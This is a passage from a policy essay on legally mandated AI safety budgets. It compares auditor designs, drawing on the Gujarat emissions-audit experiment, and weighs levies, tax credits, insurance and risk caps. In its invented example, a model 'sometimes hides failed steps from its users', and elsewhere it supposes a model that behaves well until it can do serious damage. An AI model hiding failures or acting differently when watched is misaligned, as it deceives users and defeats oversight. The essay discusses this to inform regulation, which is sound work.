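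Publishing the evidence is another problem. METR had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

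### Why there is no failure rate to count

The fentanyl programme's surveys looked good until regulators compared them with insurance claims. There is no comparable data for checking whether AI safety spending lowers the risk of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project's example of strict regulation would allow each of three companies an average risk of about 1% a month. At that level, the chance of a year without a catastrophe is 70%, and it would rise to 83% if extra spending halved the risk. A year without a catastrophe is likely either way, so it provides very little evidence about whether the spending worked.

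The three companies would need more than eight years without a catastrophe before anyone could rule out a 1% monthly risk per company with 95% confidence. This assumes that the risk stays constant, even though the companies would have replaced their models many times in that period. If a catastrophe happened, it would be too late to adjust the budget. The AI Futures Project therefore wants assessors to estimate the risk in advance, which means relying on their judgement.

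Smaller incidents can help in judging the risk, since a lab that repeatedly loses track of its agents probably isn't ready for more capable ones. But a model that behaved well until it had a chance to do serious damage might cause very few small incidents, so the incident rate could fall even if the risk didn't.

### Paying before anyone knows what works

One argument for a floor, despite this uncertainty, is that labs need people, tools and experience before a crisis, so they should start paying for them now and improve the spending later. Gan's results offer some support. Unless safety work also advances capability, a regulator who fixes a constant safety share before knowing how productive the research will be does almost as well, within 0.3 points, as one who knows.

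That is less reassuring than it sounds, because Gan's model leaves out the main difficulties with a real spending floor. The regulator in the model doesn't know how productive safety research is, but it never has to choose between a good project and a useless one. The lab has no aims of its own, so it never looks for the cheapest way to comply.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe the general problem as an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting may leave people unprotected. IFP recommends early policies that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks turn out to be small. Better security and monitoring would probably meet that standard, because labs and their customers need them anyway. Making the example lab move $1.9 billion a year into research of unknown value would be much harder to justify by that standard.

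The capacity argument is also stronger for people than for chips. If a lab saw a serious warning sign, it could move chips to safety work within days, but it couldn't train a hundred experienced safety researchers that quickly. Building up its safety staff early would give the lab people who could use the chips when it needed to.

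## Which design features make a spending rule work

Most studies of auditing compare companies that already differed in other ways. An experiment in Gujarat, India, avoided this problem by randomly choosing which factories got a new kind of auditor. Although most of the factories were textile mills, no other study tests as directly how to get honest figures from companies that would rather misreport them.

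### An experiment with auditors

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. The rules included safeguards, such as a limit of three years in a row with the same client and the loss of an auditor's licence for false reports. But plants could buy a report for as little as $200, less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors probably weren't taking them.

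Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants over two years:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of about $900, nearly twice what the other plants reported paying.
- Engineers from technical colleges returned without notice to remeasure a random fifth of the readings.
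- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, the dust and soot from their boilers. When engineers remeasured, 59% exceeded the limit. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance.

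The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from using better auditors.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network behind the experiment, puts the reduction at 28%. The 0.21 average depends partly on a few very dirty plants and drops to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the regulator rarely did much to plants that were slightly over. It usually threatened to close plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold, or cut off their power. More accurate reports therefore changed behaviour mainly where the regulator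 was likely to act on them.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, a plant can still bribe an auditor it didn't choose if nobody rechecks the readings.

Gujarat has since adopted only part of the package. From 2015, software assigned auditors to plants, which paid a fixed fee. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that the regulator wasn't sending anyone to recheck the auditors' measurements, although it had helped run the experiment and had approved rechecks in 2012. Officials read the auditors' reports instead. A legislature could likewise assign auditors to check a safety budget but never pay for rechecks.

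The accuracy bonus would be harder to apply to AI, because two competent reviewers may reasonably disagree about whether a computing job was safety work, while a second engineer can remeasure soot. Auditors paid to agree with the rechecker would start guessing what the rechecker thinks. The bonus should depend on facts such as chip-hours and missing jobs, and the regulator could use the disagreements to improve its definition of safety work. Auditors would also need several years with the same lab, since they would spend much of the first year learning its systems.

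### Inspection and responsibility

Auditors will see only part of what a lab does, so the success of a spending rule depends heavily on how well the lab polices itself. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants that had committed to finding and correcting their own breaches of environmental law. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of penalties. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to do so.

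The result about threats is harder to apply, because a plant that promises reform under threat may only want the threat to go away. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace enforcement, and their result doesn't show that penalties are useless. For a safety budget, it suggests inspecting every lab closely, giving the most attention to labs that have broken earlier commitments, and reserving heavy fines for labs that report false figures.

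A lab also needs somebody whose job is to make the policy work. A study by Kalev and colleagues that followed American workplaces over time suggests how much difference this can make. After an employer set up a committee responsible for diversity, the odds that a manager was a Black woman rose by 27%, a white woman by 19%, and a Black man by 12%. After an employer appointed full-time diversity staff, the odds rose by 11% to 14% for each group. After diversity training, the odds fell by 7% for Black women and did not clearly change for the other two groups.

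These are changes in odds from low starting points. A committee typically raised Black women's share of management jobs from 1.4% to 1.8%. Employers weren't assigned committees at random, and some may have set one up just as they began to take the problem seriously. Still, training, which was easier to adopt and report, did the least.

### Two drafts of the same law

Suppose Congress is considering two drafts of a mandated safety budget.

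| | Weak draft | Strong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 25% of R&D spending | 7% of R&D compute and 12% of R&D payroll, rising on a fixed timetable |
| Base | Whatever the lab books as R&D | All R&D in the current quarter, including contractors and failed runs |
| What counts | The lab's own definition | A list in the law, with last year's figures restated to match |
| Disclosure | One percentage a year | The cost and results of each project, with exceptions only if the auditor agrees |
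| Control | The finance department | A safety head who controls the compute and can delay a release for 30 days |
| Auditor | Chosen and paid by the lab | Assigned by the regulator and paid from a common fund, with a fifth of the work rechecked |
| Penalty | A fine for missing the floor | Any shortfall goes to an outside research fund, and fines are for false figures |

The strong draft has a much lower floor. With $8 billion of R&D compute and a $2 billion payroll, the example lab would have to spend $560 million on safety compute and $240 million on safety staff, a total of $800 million, or 8% of its R&D spending. But the law counts only dangerous-capability tests, interpretability and other published safety research. The lab now spends at most $250 million on those, so it would have to add at least $550 million.

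The payroll share is higher than the compute share because much safety research needs people more than chips.

Under the weak draft, the lab's lawyers write a definition of safety in January that includes training from human feedback, which adds $1 billion to the $600 million the lab already reports. Product reliability testing adds another $400 million. Customer traffic doubles during the year, so the filters cost an extra $200 million. The lab needs only $300 million more to reach $2.5 billion, which it budgets for new safety compute.

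In May a product team falls behind schedule and borrows half of the new chips. The finance department leaves their cost under safety because it plans to return the chips in the autumn, but it never does. In July the safety team reports that the next model sometimes hides failed steps from its users. Executives discuss the report and launch the model on time. In December an auditor who has worked for the lab for six years certifies that the lab spent 25% of its R&D budget on safety. The new safety work comes to $150 million, and the cost of the borrowed chips is the only false entry in the accounts.

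Under the strong draft, the lab restates last year's figures in January, and its safety share drops from 6% to 2.5%. This is embarrassing, but it gives everyone an accurate starting point. The regulator assigns an auditor for three years. In May, the safety head refuses the product team's request for chips.

In July the safety team finds the same fault in the next model, and the safety head delays the launch by three weeks. The board could overrule the delay only in writing, with a copy to the regulator. The team traces the fault to a badly designed training task and corrects it. A competitor launches first, and some people at the lab are still convinced the fault was harmless.

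Hiring goes slowly, so the lab spends only $190 million of the $240 million for staff, and the other $50 million goes to the outside fund. In October a recheck finds that a $60 million project on reading long documents was product research. The lab had described the project accurately, so it pays no fine, but it owes the fund another $60 million. By December it has spent $690 million on qualifying work, up from $250 million, and paid $110 million to outside researchers.

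In this invented example, the 8% floor produces $550 million of new safety spending and the 25% floor produces $150 million. A more honest lab would do better under the weak draft. But you can learn very little from a headline percentage unless you know who defined the categories and who checked them.

The strong draft could still fail if the lab appoints a safety head who never delays anything, or spends most of its new compute repeating familiar tests. Publishing the projects would let outsiders notice the repetition, but it wouldn't force the lab to choose better projects.

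If a legislature could pass only part of the strong draft, it should probably start with the definition and the assigned auditors, including the rechecks, because the other clauses rely on accurate figures. The power to delay a release might reduce risk more, but there is less evidence for it, mostly from drug factories, where quality staff can reject a batch.

### Setting the fine for false figures

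A fine for misreporting has to account for the chance that auditors miss it. Suppose a lab labels $100 million of product research as safety work, and auditors typically find a quarter of such spending. The lab keeps $100 million for its products but can expect to be fined on only $25 million, so the fine would have to exceed four times the amount found to make cheating unprofitable. If better checks found half, the fine would have to exceed only twice the amount found.

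A spending rule should penalize a lab much less for correcting its own mistake than for hiding it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an advocacy group's plan for federal regulation, would punish knowingly false statements but protect developers who find and correct errors in good faith. That would avoid the problem with financial controls, where companies that warned investors about a weakness tended to suffer more than those that kept quiet.

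The plan sets no minimum spend, but its auditing rules resemble the strong draft's. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no auditor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from a single developer. The government would do all the examinations at first, because the group thinks there is no healthy market of independent AI auditors yet. If such a market emerged, each developer would eventually choose one auditor for each type of risk and the government would assign another. The developer's chosen auditor would still have a reason to be lenient, but a marked difference between the two auditors' findings would trigger a review, much as the engineers' visits exposed false readings in Gujarat.

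### A levy or a tax credit

A government could collect a levy from labs and fund safety research itself, instead of telling labs how to spend their money. A levy of 5% of R&D spending would cost the example lab $500 million a year, and six labs of that size would contribute $3 billion a year to an independent fund. A lab couldn't meet the levy by relabeling other work as safety research, though it could still dispute which spending counts as R&D. The fund could also pay for shared research that labs tend to underfund.

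A levy could become ceremonial if labs treated the payment as the end of their responsibility. Some Indian companies that had been generous cut their giving once the law set a minimum, and a lab might reduce its own safety work in the same way. An outside fund can't monitor a lab's agents or stop a bad release. It might also favour well-known universities, judge work by the number of papers published, and support researchers who have no access to the newest models. A levy should therefore give the researchers it funds a right to study those models, and it would work better alongside a modest minimum for each lab's internal safety spending than in place of one.

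Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) proposes a 25% tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development, provided the company spends more than it did the year before. According to Axios, companies would have to publish their findings, and the Treasury and the IRS would run the program. The group took the idea to Republicans in Congress, who had almost no interest in new regulation.

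If the credit covers only the increase, the example lab would receive $100 million for raising its spending from $600 million to $1 billion, but nothing in later years for staying at $1 billion. If it instead alternated between $1 billion and $600 million over four years, it would earn $200 million in credits for half as much extra spending. Measuring the increase from a fixed base year would prevent this.

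If exceeding last year's figure earned the credit on the whole amount, raising spending from $600 million to $601 million would bring in about $150 million. Chinese companies relabelled costs to get over a similar threshold. This credit would cover research on bias, privacy and transparency as well as security, so what qualifies would often be open to dispute. Tax officials could consult technical agencies but wouldn't have to.

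A tax credit is also worth little to a lab that has no taxable profit, unless the government pays it in cash. The credit is probably the easiest of these options to pass and the least likely to change the behavior of a lab that doesn't already want to spend more.

### Insurance, a risk cap and a duty of care

Compulsory insurance would make labs pay more when their risk is higher. If a lab had to insure against $10 billion of damage, and the insurer put the chance of a full claim at 1% a year, the annual premium would be at least $100 million. Halving that chance through better monitoring would save the lab $50 million a year, so it would have a reason to buy any monitoring that cost less than that.

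Insurance can also make a company careless, because the insurer pays for accidents. Trout reviews cases in which insurers made their customers safer by inspecting them, pricing their risks individually and refusing to cover bad practices. In other cases, insurers underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information to avoid liability. A law that required cheap, broad cover for everyday harms could easily produce only a yearly questionnaire.

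Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, would limit the insurance requirement to catastrophic risks and have a single specialised insurer cover the few large developers. Ideally, the labs would own the insurer together. A lab couldn't meet the requirement through an insurer it owned alone, because it would be insuring itself. The design is sensible, but the insurer would have no history of AI catastrophes to base its premiums on, and no insurer could pay for the worst ones.

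A cap on assessed risk comes closest to the real goal. The law would let a lab continue only while assessors judged its chance of causing a catastrophe to be below, say, 1% a month. The lab could then spend whatever it needed to stay under the cap. But when companies in Gujarat paid their own auditors, most of the reported readings fell just below the limit, and the same could happen to risk estimates if labs pay their assessors. An engineer could return to the factory with an instrument and prove the auditors wrong, but no instrument exists for measuring the risk of an AI catastrophe.

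The regulator could use several independent assessors, but the law would have to specify how to combine their estimates. If three assessors put the monthly risk at 0.4%, 0.9% and 3%, the lab must stop if the rule uses the average, 1.4%, but may carry on if it uses the median, 0.9%. Publishing all three estimates with the reasons for them would help, because the disagreement may matter more than either summary.

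A legal duty of care would require labs to take reasonable precautions and let courts decide, usually after an accident, whether they had. It would cover dangers nobody thought to list, but it could become ceremonial, as American employment law partly did, if judges accepted committees and written policies as proof of care. It would also do little to prevent catastrophes too large for a lab to pay for.

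A spending floor could weaken a duty of care if labs used it as a defence. After an accident, the example lab's lawyers would point out that it had spent more than the law required. The federal rules proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation would give developers no immunity or presumption in their favour for complying, and a safety budget law should include the same clause. The duty of care would then still apply to whatever the budget failed to cover.

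### Cost, capture, rivals and expertise

The strong draft would cost the example lab $550 million in new spending, plus perhaps $20 million for audits. The power to delay releases could cost almost as much. If a new model would earn $150 million a week, a three-week delay holds up $450 million of sales. Most of that money would arrive later, but some customers might go to a competitor and stay there.

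Whether a spending rule is worthwhile depends on how much danger it removes, which nobody can measure. Even for pollution, Duflo and colleagues offer only a tentative estimate that their reforms cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. This uncertainty is a good reason to start with a low spending floor and make the law expire unless legislators renew it. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests nine years for its own plan, which seems very long for AI. Three or four years would force a review while people still remembered what the rule was for.

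Critics may also expect the labs to capture the system. Most people who know enough to write the list of qualifying work are current, former or aspiring lab employees. A waiting period before auditors could join a lab would help, as would inspecting the auditors and having a separate body do the rechecks. None of these measures would protect the system permanently. The experiment in Gujarat lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually have begun colluding with the auditors. The published list of projects may be more durable, because academics and rival labs could read it and complain without being appointed.

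The worry about foreign rivals is serious, but the size of the effect depends on the draft. The strong draft would leave the example lab about $8.85 billion for other research, 77% more than a foreign lab with $5 billion. If the lab honestly met a 25% floor instead, its lead would be only 50%.

Delays are harder to defend on these grounds, because the lab that finds a problem waits while its American competitors carry on. If every lab had to run the same tests before a release, a competitor with the same fault would probably have to wait too. A lab delayed because its model was worse would have less reason to complain.

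The last objection is that regulators don't know enough. New York's department for workers and consumers had trouble enforcing a much simpler law on hiring software. A spending rule needs less expertise than a risk cap, since an official can check chip-hours and job descriptions without predicting what a model will do. It still needs people who can tell safety research from product research, and they are expensive. A fee of 0.1% of R&D from six labs the size of the example lab would raise $60 million a year, enough to employ 120 people at $500,000 each. An AI regulator would also start with about half a dozen companies, far fewer than the roughly 20,000 plants Gujarat's regulator had to oversee.
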